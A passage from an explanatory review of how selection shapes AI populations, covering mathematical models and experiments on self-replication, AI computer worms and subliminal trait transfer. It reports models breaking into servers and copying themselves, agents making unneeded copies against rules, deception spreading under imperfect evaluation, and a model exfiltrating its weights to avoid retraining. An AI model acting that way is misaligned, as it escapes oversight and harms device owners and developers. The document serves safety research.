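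Imperfect inheritance can stop the spread. If developers remove the trait from 5% of the variant's copies in every cycle, the variant levels off at 45% of the population. If they remove it from more than about 9%, the variant dies out. Repairs only need to offset the copying advantage, so they can miss some copies, but they have to reach every lineage. If the original developer fixes its own copies and the makers of derivative models do nothing, the trait keeps its full 10% advantage among the derivatives, and those that carry it can still take over.

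### Systems that design their successors

In 1930 the statistician Ronald Fisher showed that average fitness can't fall if inheritance is perfect. The result follows from the Price equation when the trait z is fitness itself. Average fitness then rises each cycle by the variance of fitness divided by average fitness, and a variance can't be negative. Harris points out that this reasoning fails for AI systems that design their own successors, since a successor may have almost nothing in common with its parent.

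His model replaces small random mutations with an endlessly branching tree of programs. Each program determines which successors it proposes. People control only how much computing power each program's descendants receive, and this allocation is the program's fitness.

A program's long-run success then depends on its successors' fitness as well as its own. Suppose one program triples in number in the first cycle but designs successors that only replace themselves, while a second program and all its successors grow by half in every cycle. After three cycles the first program has 3 descendants and the second has about 3.4, and the gap keeps widening. Harris calls a lineage's long-run growth factor per cycle its lineage exponent, which is 1 for the first program and 1.5 for the second.

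Average fitness in this model can fall towards zero if programs keep designing worse successors. Harris proves that, if two conditions hold, it instead converges on the highest level any program can reach. Fitness must have an upper limit, and every program must have at least some fixed chance of producing a "locked" copy, which produces only exact copies of itself. Locked copies preserve progress that later redesigns might lose.

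Harris then supposes that human evaluators can't fully distinguish useful systems from those that only seem useful. A program's fitness is now the sum of one part from real capability and another from deceiving its evaluators. Under the same two conditions, both parts rise to their maximum. Deception spreads even though people control all the computing power and would never knowingly reward deception. Harris suggests allocating computing power by objective tests instead of human judgement. Systems might still find ways to cheat on the tests, but they would gain nothing from fooling a person.

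This result assumes that capability and deception are independent. If deceptive systems were worse at their work, or if evaluators cut off every system they caught, the two parts wouldn't simply add together. The model also leaves out merged AI models and interactions between AI systems. The theorem describes where a population ends up given unlimited time, which may be very different from its state after 50 cycles.

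### Does AI treat people worse as it spreads?

People in Harris's model never lose control over computing power. In a 2026 article in *AI & Society*, the philosopher Brendan Kelters argues that human influence over AI would shrink as AI spreads, and calls the result "Systematic Alignment Decay".

Durham University's *New paper identifies significant new threat posed by AI proliferation*, a summary of the article, lists three relations that can sustain a norm of treating another party kindly: kinship with that party, its power to reward and its power to threaten. AI systems aren't related to people. Rewards and threats require power over a shared environment, and people lose some of that power whenever AI systems take over a role. Kelters therefore expects that the more influence AI systems have, the worse they will treat people once selection has had its full effect.

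Better training methods wouldn't remove this pressure, because it would act on whatever systems developers built. The argument also doesn't require a rogue or superhuman system. The decline might lag behind the spread of AI, so society could pass the safe level without noticing. Since nobody can tell where that level is, Kelters recommends having as little AI as possible.

The premise resembles Kulveit and colleagues' claim that institutions serve people because they depend on people, but it is about AI systems. It has a similar weakness, because AI can spread without people losing the power to reward and punish it. A country could run a billion AI systems and still decide which of them receive electricity. The argument also gives no rate or threshold, so it is consistent with a decline over 20 years or over 2,000.

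### When helping people pays

*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) provides thresholds from a model in which each copy of an AI system either puts all its resources into replication or devotes a fraction c of them to something useful to people. Helpful copies therefore multiply more slowly in ordinary cycles. Occasionally a shock, such as a fault in shared weights or an energy shortage, hits every copy in a lineage at once, and people choose which copies to restore. If people mostly restore the helpful ones, helping slows a lineage's replication slightly in most cycles but benefits it greatly in the few when a shock hits.

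When people offer only this kind of support, a lineage grows fastest in the long run if the share of its copies that help is

h = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s)/(2s − 1) − (1 − p)a/(2s − 1)

or zero if the formula gives a negative number, and one if it gives more than one. Here p is the probability of a shock in any cycle, and a is the lineage's ability to recover on its own, as a fraction of the help people give. People restore a helpful copy with probability s and an unhelpful one with probability 1 − s, so s measures how accurately they direct their help. The formula applies when s is above one half. At one half, people don't distinguish between the two, and no helpfulness survives.

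If shocks occur in 2% of cycles and helping costs 10% of a copy's resources, the formula gives these results:

| Accuracy of human help (s) | Ability to recover alone (a) | Share of copies that help (h) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 20% |
| 95% | 0 | 15% |
| 95% | 10% | 4% |
| 95% | 15% | 0 |
| 85% | 0 | 0 |

In the last row, the lineage depends completely on people but still doesn't help them, because too much of their support goes to copies that didn't help. This qualifies Butler's hope, which Lo and Zhao quote, that machines will be kind to us because they need us.

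Under the formula, Kelters would be right if people could offer only a fixed total amount of help. Each system would then receive less as copies multiplied, so a would rise and helpfulness would decline. But if the systems can't recover alone at all, a stays at zero however many copies there are, and their behaviour doesn't change. In this model, the number of copies matters only through its effect on how well the systems can manage without people.

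People might also stop checking which systems deserve their help. Checking takes effort, and everyone benefits from the better behaviour it produces, including people who never check. In the model, when these benefits are fully shared, people who check have fewer descendants than people who don't, and they eventually disappear. This is one of the model's less convincing parts, because checking AI systems is a job for institutions, which can pay inspectors whether or not anyone inherits the habit.

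Lo and Zhao also simulate how the human and AI populations affect each other's growth. Two of their runs differ only in when shocks occur. People and AI both flourish in the run with five shocks in the first human generation, but the human population declines towards zero in the run with only one. Early shocks slow the growth of AI and give people time to build up their capacity to help, which makes helpfulness more worthwhile. Someone who judged safety by counting early failures would therefore have preferred the run in which the human population declined. Across 1,000 runs with different sequences of shocks, people came out ahead in 52%.

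Stricter control also does not always produce better behaviour. In one numerical example, people cut the replication of systems they judge to be unhelpful, and they misjudge 10% of cases. Systems that really comply do best only if the cut is between about 12% and 56%. Below that range, systems that ignore the rules do best. Above it, systems that spend resources on looking helpful do best, because mistaken penalties hold back truly helpful systems too much.

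The model makes several strong assumptions, including that copies act independently and that AI affects human population growth according to a simple formula. It also assumes that people reward past helpfulness, whereas a real company might restore whichever system earns it the most money.

Two companion papers consider learning as well as selection. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) models a population after its environment changes, when only one individual in 10,000 already behaves in the best way. Selection alone takes an average of 145 generations to recover 99% of the lost growth. This falls to 22 generations if individuals can pass on what they learn, and to about four if they can also test ten variations of themselves in each generation. But if they measure their progress against a slightly wrong target, they approach that target just as fast. Selection can eventually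 correct the error, but it takes longest when the error is small, because a small error reduces growth only slightly.

*Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026), the other companion paper, models an agent that weighs its task against a rule of conduct using fixed weights. As the task becomes more valuable, the agent eventually chooses it over the rule almost every time, so its conduct can get worse even if no one changes the rule.

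### Breeding or wild evolution?

Boudry and Friederich (2025), in *The Selfish Machine?*, object that dog breeding meets Lewontin's three conditions too. Dogs vary, puppies resemble their parents, and breeders let some dogs have more puppies than others. Yet many breeds are meek and obedient, because breeders stop aggressive dogs from reproducing. The outcome of selection depends on who selects and what they want. People currently decide which AI systems to develop, release and withdraw, and few of them want a system that deceives them or resists being switched off. Such traits should therefore make a system less likely to have successors.

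On this view, Hendrycks relies on two meanings of natural selection. AI development fits the broad meaning, which includes breeding, but the prediction of selfishness follows only from the narrow one, in which nobody chooses. Boudry and Friederich add that engineers can partly foresee the effects of a change, redesign a system from scratch and borrow features from unrelated lineages, which makes AI development less like evolution in the wild. Competition also doesn't always reward recklessness. Airlines compete for passengers, and flying has become much safer because passengers care about safety and regulators enforce it. A clever AI system that hid its selfishness from its breeders would have to be selfish already, so breeding wouldn't explain how it became selfish.

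Harris's result is a partial answer to this last point. The systems in that model have no hidden aims, and deception spreads because evaluators mistake it for quality.

A broader reply is that nobody directs the market as a whole. Thousands of companies and millions of users each choose the AI system that suits them, and together their choices select which systems multiply, without a breeder planning the result. Tomato growers, for example, preferred varieties that ripened evenly and survived transport, and tomatoes lost flavour even though shoppers never asked for that. Boudry and Friederich accept that markets can have results nobody intended, but they see no reason why those results should include a desire for power.

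Harm can accumulate even if no system seeks power. The defect in the insurance example saves an insurer only two cents a claim on average, too little to affect its choice of software. But a variant that underpaid by $200 in one decision out of 50 would save $4 a claim. An insurer that compared the two products might see the lower costs, miss the reason for them and buy the variant, unintentionally selecting for underpayment.

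Aviation is a poor guide to cases like this. Plane crashes are public and people know which airline was responsible, so passengers and regulators can punish it. They can't punish a company for a harm nobody has noticed, just as breeders can't remove a fault they can't see. The breeding objection is therefore strong against the prediction that AI systems will become power-hungry by default, but much weaker against the concern that traits resembling good service will slowly spread.

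The objection would also no longer apply if AI systems began to copy themselves without human approval. Boudry and Friederich compare this to domestic animals going feral and agree with Hendrycks that it could be very dangerous.

### What researchers would have to measure

Anyone who wanted to apply these models to real AI systems would first have to decide what to count. Lo and Zhao count units of computing power, so one large model may be many individuals. Researchers who counted downloads or derivative models instead would be studying different populations, and a variant could be gaining ground in one while losing it in another. They would then have to measure several quantities:

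- **Copying advantage:** how many more copies a variant with the trait leaves per cycle. To show that the trait causes the difference, researchers would have to allow for price, quality and other reasons for a model's popularity. Counts of publicly released models are a start.
- **Inheritance:** how often the trait survives fine-tuning, merging and distillation, which researchers have begun to study by evolving small language models in the laboratory.
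- **Harm:** how much damage the trait does each time someone uses the system, and how many lineages a correction reaches.
- **Deception:** for Harris's model, how much of a system's success with evaluators comes from misleading them, and how likely it is to pass on an exact copy of itself.
- **Human influence:** for Kelters's argument, how much power people have over which systems survive, and how quickly they lose it as AI spreads.
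- **Dependence:** for Lo and Zhao's model, how often shocks occur, what helping costs, how accurately people direct their support and how well systems recover alone. Lo and Zhao consider such quantities hard to estimate and describe their thresholds as theoretical conditions, not forecasts.

The length of a cycle matters as much as any of these factors. Lo and Zhao assume that training and deploying a new generation takes between three months and a year, so the variant with a 10% advantage would need 48 cycles, or 12 to 48 years, to reach half the population. With a 1% advantage, it would need about 460 cycles, or more than a century. Hendrycks expects AI systems could eventually produce several generations within minutes. At ten minutes a cycle, 48 cycles would take eight hours.

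## Experiments on whether AI systems copy themselves

The comparison with dog breeding holds only while people decide which AI systems get copied, and several research groups have tested how close the systems are to copying themselves. News reports often reduce the results to one claim, that AI can now replicate itself, but the experiments bear on three different questions:

- Can a system copy itself when someone tells it to?
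- Does it make copies when nobody has asked for them?
- Do the copies keep running outside a test, on computers whose owners would want to remove them?

Some AI systems can copy themselves when asked, at least when researchers make the task fairly easy. Some also make copies without being asked, though mostly when a task or a threat gives them a reason to. None of the experiments shows copies persisting outside a test.

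### Copying on instruction

In *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025) at Fudan University in Shanghai tested whether systems built on 32 open-weight models could copy themselves. To succeed, a system had to create a separate, running copy with all the functions of the original, which takes more than duplicating a file. The researchers connected each model to agent software, which lets a model run commands on a computer and react to the results. They then told the system to replicate itself on a second virtual machine and supplied the login details, but didn't explain how to do it.

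Eleven of the 32 systems succeeded at least once in ten attempts, according to the abstract and the main results, although a later passage gives the figure as nine. The two best systems succeeded seven times each, and a model with 14 billion parameters, small enough to run on a good personal computer, succeeded three times. Ten attempts are too few for precise rates. Seven successes are compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 40% and 90%, and a system that succeeds one time in five would fail all ten attempts in 11% of cases. Some of the 21 systems that never succeeded may therefore be capable of it. The models all came out by January 2025, and the more capable ones tended to do better, so newer models should succeed more often.

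RepliBench, which the UK AI Security Institute published in 2025, separately tests the skills an AI system needs to copy itself. They fall into four areas: obtaining resources, getting hold of a model's weights, installing the model on new computers and staying there. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) summarises the results, in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, scored above 50% on 15 of 20 groups of tasks.

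That score gives a model credit if at least one of ten attempts succeeds, so a model that succeeds in only 7% of attempts would score about 52%. High scores on separate skills don't guarantee success at the whole task. If copying took eight steps and a model managed each of them 80% of the time, it would complete all eight only 17% of the time.

*SOCK* (Raizada, Chavarria et al., 2025) ranks AI systems on two scales from 0 to 5. The replication scale runs from copying a file within one folder to spreading across networks. The persistence scale runs from a copy that stops when the original does to one embedded in a computer's hardware. Eight models attempted five tasks each and passed 26 of the 40 attempts, reaching level 2 on both scales. None of the tasks went above level 2, so the result doesn't show whether the models could have gone further. The tasks involved copying the agent's code,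 not the model's weights, and in some a harmless program could stand in for a copy of the agent.

### Breaking into other computers

Pan and colleagues gave their systems access to the second machine. A computer worm, a program that spreads from one computer to the next without human help, has to gain access by itself. Air and colleagues, at the research group Palisade, told models to break into a vulnerable server, copy a model onto it and start the copy.

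| Model | Attempts | Refusals | Successes | Success rate without refusals | Success rate overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | 26 | 1 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 31 | 0 | 4 | 13% | 13% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 124 | 77 | 9 | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 59 | 11 | 16 | 33% | 27% |
| GPT-5.4 | 82 | 46 | 12 | 33% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40 | 4 | 29 | 81% | 72% |

Air and colleagues emphasise success rates that exclude refusals, which is reasonable for a study of ability. Refusals are also a weak safeguard, because they depended on how the researchers described the task, and anyone with an open-weight model can train it not to refuse. The success rates are rising fast. Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, succeeded in 6% of attempts, while Opus 4.6, from nine months later, succeeded in 81%.

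Claude and GPT-5.4 copied Qwen's weights instead of their own, which their developers keep private and the models couldn't access. The Qwen models copied themselves. In one demonstration, the researchers gave Qwen3.6-27B a single instruction on a machine in Canada. It copied itself to a server in the United States, and later copies reached Finland and India, all in 2 hours and 41 minutes. Each copy passed the original instruction to the next.

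The servers were easy targets. Each had one deliberate weakness, no defences, and login details stored where real servers rarely keep them. The instructions also gave each server's address. A real target would need a powerful graphics processor (GPU), the type of chip that runs most AI models. Air and colleagues think finding enough suitable servers is probably the main obstacle to this kind of copying on the open internet, but they didn't test that step.

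In June 2026, *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, by Guan, Blanchard and colleagues at the University of Toronto and elsewhere, described a prototype worm that runs on an open-weight model. The researchers tested it in 15 week-long runs on an isolated network of 33 virtual machines that imitated a company's computers. Unlike an ordinary worm, which carries a fixed set of attacks and can be stopped by a software update, it worked out a new attack for each machine. It copied itself to an average of 20.4 machines per run, or 62% of the network, and the longest chains of copies reached seven generations.

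Only 306 of the worm's 954 attempts produced a new copy, but other copies kept trying the same machines until one got in. The model made so many errors when it tried to install itself that the researchers built special tools for that step. In the main runs, each new copy of the agent software relied on a shared pool of GPUs, so the model itself didn't have to move. When the researchers tested moving the model separately, it worked in 22 of 32 attempts.

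Every machine on the network had at least one weakness, and none had antivirus software or an active firewall. Guan and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test whether the worm could find rare weak points in a well-protected network. They also left out features that would have helped the worm hide, so the prototype isn't an upper limit on what a criminal could build.

### Copies on cheap devices

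Some sceptics think AI models are too big to spread unnoticed. Experts quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* say that moving hundreds of gigabytes across a monitored company network would probably look suspicious. One of them, Watkins, worries more about criminals who use AI agents to speed up ordinary attacks than about a leading model loose on the internet. The objection about size is strongest for the largest models. Qwen3.5-122B, which Air and colleagues tested, takes up about 119 gigabytes, but smaller models are easier to move and can run on many more machines.

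In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Anthropic researchers Zhou and Freeman (2026) found that a 9-billion-parameter model could get an AI model running on eight of nine types of hardware. They also split a 26-billion-parameter model across 15 cheap Android TV boxes, where it ran at only 0.39 tokens (roughly, word fragments) per second. At that speed, a 100-word reply would take between five and six minutes.

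Researchers tested the full copying process on eight cloud machines that imitated Android devices, on a network closed off from the internet. *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位, reports that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, got a model running on all eight machines in four of five trials and on seven in the other.

Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the operating system Rocky Linux, replied that the experiments showed no self-replication, hacking or agency, and that Anthropic had engineered the setup to succeed. The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) records similar objections from the AI researcher Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and the technology site The Register. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, was more sympathetic and took the work as a reminder to watch for thresholds in what AI can do.

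The critics are right about this experiment. The imitation devices had an entry point that required no login, which is why Zhou and Freeman call their result an upper bound on success in the real world. Reuters also noted, in *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026), that the tests left out some security steps. GLM-5.2 was too large for the devices and ran on a separate server. It spread a different model, with 8 billion parameters, rather than itself, as Claude did when it copied Qwen.

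But the criticism doesn't apply to all the research. Qwen3.6-27B is a fairly small model, and in the Palisade tests it broke into servers and copied itself, though onto machines with far better chips than a TV box has. Nobody has yet demonstrated a model that is capable enough to do the whole job and small enough to do it from cheap devices.

Zhou and Freeman roughly estimate that small models will match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate. Such a model would still be limited by the speed of the hijacked devices it ran on. According to 量子位, they calculated that a network of two million such devices, the size one real criminal network reached, could run about 133,000 copies at once, with the combined computing power of only about 40 high-end AI chips.

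### Copies that nobody asked for

All of these tests began with an order to copy. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Dive into the Agent Matrix*, instead gave 21 models ordinary operational work and counted the copies they made. In one task, an agent had to keep an online service healthy as demand rose. Two more copies of the service were enough. Over ten runs, Claude Sonnet 4 added 20 copies, exactly two per run, while Qwen2.5-72B added 66. Across both of the study's tasks, more than half of the models showed a marked tendency to make more copies than they needed.

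In the other task, an automated process kept shutting down copies of the service, and the agent had to keep the service available. Claude Sonnet 4 made too many copies in nine of ten runs and Qwen2.5-72B in none, the reverse of their order in the previous task. A model's inclination to copy itself therefore depends heavily on the situation, and a test in one situation is a poor guide to what the model will do in another.

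Zhang and colleagues also repeated the first task with a rule against using the cluster's computing resources. Claude 3.7 Sonnet stopped making copies, and OpenAI's o4-mini made them in two runs out of ten, down from nine. Qwen3-32B still made copies in nine runs. The researchers describe the Claude models as fully compliant, but their own figures show that Claude Sonnet 4 made as many copies as before.

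When the researchers added that failure would lead to the agent's shutdown and replacement, o4-mini made copies in three of ten runs instead of two. They see this as a concerning tendency to put self-preservation ahead of the rules, but one extra run could easily be chance.

"Copying" is also milder here than in the worm experiments. The agents used permitted tools to start more instances of a service they were already running. The weights of models such as Claude never left their developers' servers. A human engineer with the same task would have added copies too, so the worrying behaviour is that the agents added too many and broke rules.

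Pan and colleagues report that a system based on Qwen2.5-72B copied itself to another machine after they gave it a file explaining that an upgrade would permanently shut it down and asked it to keep the system operating during the change. They had not mentioned replication, but an instruction to keep a system running is close to a request for a copy. The result also comes from a single staged trial.

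Stronger evidence comes from a 2024 experiment by Greenblatt and colleagues, which Air and colleagues cite. The researchers trained Claude 3 Opus on documents indicating that it would be retrained to comply with harmful requests. The model then exfiltrated its weights, sending them out of its developer's control, in 35% to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% without that training. The researchers had given the model both a motive and an opportunity to do this. The UK AI Security Institute, by contrast, has reported no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its evaluations, even though its measure of models' ability to replicate rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025.

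These findings are consistent with one another if systems copy themselves mainly when copying serves some other goal. Air and colleagues expect such goals to become more common as companies train agents to work alone on longer tasks, because an agent that someone switches off halfway can't finish. Meanwhile, Anthropic has removed autonomous replication from the thresholds that trigger stricter safeguards, and OpenAI no longer makes the release of a model depend on it.

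Whether an AI system is inclined to copy itself matters less if a person is willing to tell it to. Criminals already release worms, and a worm built on AI would need only one instruction at the start. The experiments on whether systems are able to copy themselves are the relevant ones for that danger.

### A fast worm is an incident

The WannaCry worm locked hundreds of thousands of computers within days in 2017 and disrupted Britain's National Health Service. Another worm, NotPetya, caused more than $10 billion in damage later that year. Investigators could identify when each attack happened, whom it harmed and what caused it. An AI worm that spread in the same way might be much worse, but event-based assessment would detect it. It would add to accumulative harm only if some copies survived the clean-up unnoticed, or if investigators couldn't trace the damage to them.

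A population of copies survives only if copies are made faster than they are removed. Suppose each copy makes a new one every 20 days, and owners find and remove a copy after 10 days on average. Each copy leaves an average of half a successor, so the population dies out. If removal takes 40 days, each copy leaves an average of two successors, and the population grows. Nobody tried to remove copies in the worm experiments, so the experiments measured only copying.

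Air and colleagues compare the 30 to 60 minutes their models needed for each copy with the ten days a typical company takes to detect an intrusion. At those rates, copying would far outpace detection. But their models already had a target. Finding one on the real internet might take weeks, and that search time could determine whether the population of copies grows or shrinks.

Rapid growth would also draw attention. Zhou and Freeman expect a worm on household devices to spread slowly, taking days to double. If the number of infected devices doubled every five days, one infection would still grow to more than a million in 100 days, and someone would probably notice. The most important case for accumulative harm is therefore one in which copies spread slowly among neglected devices or stop spreading. Each copy might use a little electricity and send a few fraudulent messages a day. An owner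 who noticed might replace the device and never report it.

Tracing such copies could be difficult. The Toronto worm could alter its own code after taking over a machine, so Guan and colleagues couldn't rely on the worm's activity logs and had to check each machine directly. The copies in the Palisade tests differed in how they were set up and how they had reached their targets, so investigators who found two of them in different countries might treat them as unrelated. The researchers in these experiments knew where every machine was, but nobody would know that after a real release.

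### People make most of the copies

The Toronto worm made 306 copies in 15 week-long runs. People download OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b more than 306 times in an average hour, and companies start and stop copies of their private models whenever demand changes. People and companies do almost all the copying that could currently cause harm to accumulate, and the insurers' underpayments in the earlier example required only this kind of copying. It is easier to limit in one respect, because a company can decide to run fewer copies of its own models.

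The boundary between human and automatic copying may become less clear as companies let agents manage their own computing services. Qwen2.5-72B made 46 more copies than it needed in ten runs of the first task that Zhang and colleagues set. If a hypothetical company had 200 agents that behaved the same way, each with one busy period a week, and nobody removed the surplus, it would gain about 920 unnecessary copies every week. No agent would have broken into anything, and the company might notice only that its computing bill kept rising.

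## Experiments on what passes from one copy or version to the next

An exact copy of a model has all of its defects, so surplus copies like those that Qwen2.5-72B started can increase the amount of a harm but don't change its kind. Changes in kind come when someone makes a new version. Researchers building the mathematical models had to assume how much of a trait survives that step, but experimenters have begun to measure it by training models on one another's output over several generations. They have also studied how habits spread, without any training, between agents that read one another's work.

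### A language model that trains its own offspring

Hintze (2026) asks in *Self-Replicating Language Models* whether language models could evolve in Darwin's sense, and compares five ways a model might reproduce.

| Way of reproducing | What offspring inherit | Source of variation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the weights file | All the weights, exactly | None | Replicates but can't evolve |
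| Write a program that trains a new model | The program | Slips in writing the program | Replicates and improves under selection |
| Copy the weights with random changes | Slightly altered weights | The random changes | Dies out, stops changing, or improves a little |
| Teach a new model from the parent's output | The program and some of the parent's knowledge | Slips in writing the program | Passes on the program well but the knowledge only in part |
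| Copy the weights and fine-tune the copy | The weights and a set of training texts | Changes to the texts | Not tested |

Exact copying can't produce evolution by itself, because it never creates a new variant. Selection can still favour one existing variant over another.

For the second way, Hintze used a 1,791-byte program that Claude Opus 5.5 had written. The program trains a small model of about 1.2 million parameters to recite the program itself. When prompted with "Let there be life!", the trained model writes out the program, and control software runs the new text to train the next model. The model samples each character at random from learned probabilities, so it occasionally writes a wrong one, and these errors serve as the mutations.

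Hintze followed one line of descent for three generations and had each model write 20 offspring programs. The three generations produced 14, 15 and 14 exact copies. The other 17 offspring contained copying errors, all of them fatal, because almost any change to computer code breaks it. To find out whether offspring inherit harmless errors, Hintze then added about 1,000 bytes of comments, which computers ignore. One model wrote "evs." for "ever" in a comment. All 20 of its offspring repeated the mistake, and so did all 20 offspring of one of those.

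To test selection, Hintze designed a model that reproduced itself exactly only 5.5% of the time and let a population of 100 compete for computing power. After 16 generations, the figure was 92%. Two mutations caused most of the improvement, one by making the model larger and the other by making it learn faster. In an earlier run, Hintze had selected parents only for how little computing power they used to replicate. A mutant that barely trained its offspring took 99 of the 100 places in generation 17. Its offspring couldn't reproduce, and the population died out in the next generation.

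In longer runs, content that did not affect selection accumulated errors. One lineage carried 100 facts that had no effect on its success. After 300 steps, 26 of them contained errors, and the model answered 84 of the 100 questions correctly. Hintze selected another lineage for its skill at a simple game of catching small falling blocks and avoiding large ones. After 107 steps it played perfectly, but parts of its copying program had decayed.

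Something similar could happen to released models. Developers choose new versions partly by their scores on popular tests, so a quality that nobody tests could get worse from version to version. The comparison is loose, though, because Hintze's models lost facts through errors in copying text, whereas fine-tuning alters weights.

The populations that copied their weights with random changes did badly. At the highest of four mutation rates, most of 100 populations died out, and 12 stopped changing. In those 12, a mutation had commented out the line of code that makes mutations, so the copies were exact. Because none of these copies was defective, they took over. Hintze concludes that selection favours accurate copying and so may end this kind of evolution. A population in that state can't get worse, but it keeps any defects it already has.

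All these models were tiny and contained little knowledge beyond their own program. Hintze tested teaching with Qwen3-0.6B, one of the smallest real language models. The parent generated a large body of text, and a new model with random weights was trained to imitate it. Two billion tokens took about two days on a rented high-end chip. The child passed on the reproductive program reliably, but its margin over random guessing on standard tests was only about a third of its parent's. It retained the facts its parent was most confident about better than other facts.

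Better teaching would need much more text. Qwen3-0.6B learned from about 36 trillion tokens, 18,000 times as many as its child. Hintze estimates that teaching 100 children with 10 billion tokens each would take four and a half years on one consumer graphics card. Larger models would need even more computation, since the computation per token grows with the number of parameters. The smallest model that wrote a working self-replicating program had 27 billion parameters, 45 times as many as Qwen3-0.6B.

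These drawbacks are an obstacle to models evolving without human help. They hardly affect the lineages in use, because developers don't rebuild a model from its own output when they can copy its weights and fine-tune the copy. Hintze did not test copying and fine-tuning, which is by far the most common way models reproduce and relies on people to supply the variation.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

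A company that distils a model usually wants its skills without its faults, and might try to remove the faults by filtering the training data. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues found that a trait can pass through data that seem to have nothing to do with it. They called this subliminal learning, and *Nature* published the work in 2026. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment in these steps:

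1. They told a teacher model that it loved a certain animal, such as cats.
2. They asked the teacher to continue lists of random three-digit numbers.
3. They threw out every reply that contained anything except numbers and separators, and kept 10,000 of the rest.
4. They fine-tuned a student on these numbers. The student never saw the instruction about cats.
5. They asked the student questions such as "What is your favorite animal?"

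Student models often named the teacher's favorite animal. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, but only for some animals in the open-weight model Qwen2.5-7B. The trait passed even though their filter had removed 23% to 38% of the teacher's replies, and a careful developer might have considered the remaining data clean.

For a trait to pass from teacher to student, the two usually need to share a base model, the model both started from. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) tests this with a million number sequences generated by a Qwen model with a preference for cats. A student built on the same Qwen model named cats in 57% to 80% of its answers, depending on the training settings. A student built on Meta's Llama did so in only a few per cent of its answers, up from none of 1,000 before training.

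Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that helps explain this condition. In simplified form, let d be the small change in weights that turned the base model into the teacher. If the student starts from the same base, the teacher's answers to any set of prompts differ from the student's by about Jd, where the matrix J describes how answers respond to small changes in the weights. A small training step that reduces the squared difference moves the student's weights by a positive multiple of JᵀJd. The part of this movement that goes in the teacher's direction is proportional to

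d·(JᵀJd) = |Jd|²

A square can't be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher along d, whether the prompts are about cats or numbers. A student with a different base has a different J, and the guarantee no longer applies. The theorem doesn't show how far the student will move, or that it will acquire any particular trait.

In practice the effect is fragile. Nief and colleagues found it when they used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), but not when they fine-tuned all the weights. LoRA is a common fine-tuning method that takes relatively little compute. It trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged. The effect also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction that precedes a conversation. In one test, a student mentioned wolves in 9% of its answers before training. After training, it mentioned them in 50% of its answers under the system prompt used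 in training and in 13% under a blank one.

The requirement for a shared base is also less strict when the data are ordinary language. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes training sets of paired answers, with one answer in each pair marked as better. By choosing which pairs to include, researchers passed on sycophancy, a tendency to flatter and agree, to students built on different models. Because the pairs were deliberately selected, the result is better evidence about sabotage than about accidents.

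Many derivative models share a base with the model whose output they learn from, and many developers use LoRA, so subliminal transfer could happen in real lineages. It is less likely in DeepSeek's distillation of R1 into Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math, because the teacher and students had different bases. Distillation can also pass on habits that are visible in the training data. *Agent trajectories as programs* (2026) compares Claude 3.7 Sonnet with SWE-agent-LM-32B, which learned from records of Claude's programming work, and finds that the student picked up its teacher's full range of actions.

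### Do inherited traits fade or grow?

It takes more than one training step to show whether a trait will last. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) followed a preference for owls through ten generations of models. They trained a copy of Qwen2.5-7B to prefer owls, had it write number sequences, and trained a fresh copy of the original model on the filtered sequences. That copy then wrote the numbers used to train the next one, and so on. Across three such lineages, the first teachers mentioned owls in every answer to questions about animals. The share fell to 55.6% in the first generation and 21.1% in the tenth, while the original model never mentioned owls in 300 answers.

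Under a blank system prompt, however, none of the tenth-generation models' 180 answers mentioned an owl. The models' internal activity was still shifted in the same direction as that of the owl-loving teachers. Adding this shift to the original model made it mention owls in about 19% of its answers, even under the blank prompt. A developer who tested the models only under that prompt would have concluded that the trait was gone, but users with the standard prompt would still have encountered it.

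These rates don't apply to lineages in general. Vo and colleagues chose two of the three lineages because an unusually large share of their teachers' output passed the filter. Among eight teachers trained in the same way, that share ranged from 1.5% to 96.5%. A student that receives very little data may inherit nothing. Each generation also started from the same base model and learned from a single parent, whereas real models learn from many sources.

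In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) tested whether traits grow when training data openly express them. They gave models one of seven traits, including sycophancy, misanthropy and a superstitious belief in luck, and trained each new version on text from the previous one. The traits usually stayed about as strong or faded. A trait grew substantially in only 12 of the 270 runs that used documents as training data. Growth in the runs that used chat answers was hard to reproduce. When the researchers repeated two of these runs ten times each with different random seeds, belief in luck never grew again, and sycophancy grew in five of the ten repeats. Models whose traits grew often became incoherent, and one ended up writing mostly rows of emojis.

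The exception was preference training, which trains a model on pairs of answers to produce the kind marked as better. Roe and colleagues marked the latest version's answers as better than the original model's and kept training the same model in each round. Some traits grew over successive rounds, in some runs to an extreme, while the answers stayed fairly coherent. When each round started from the original model instead, most of the growth disappeared.

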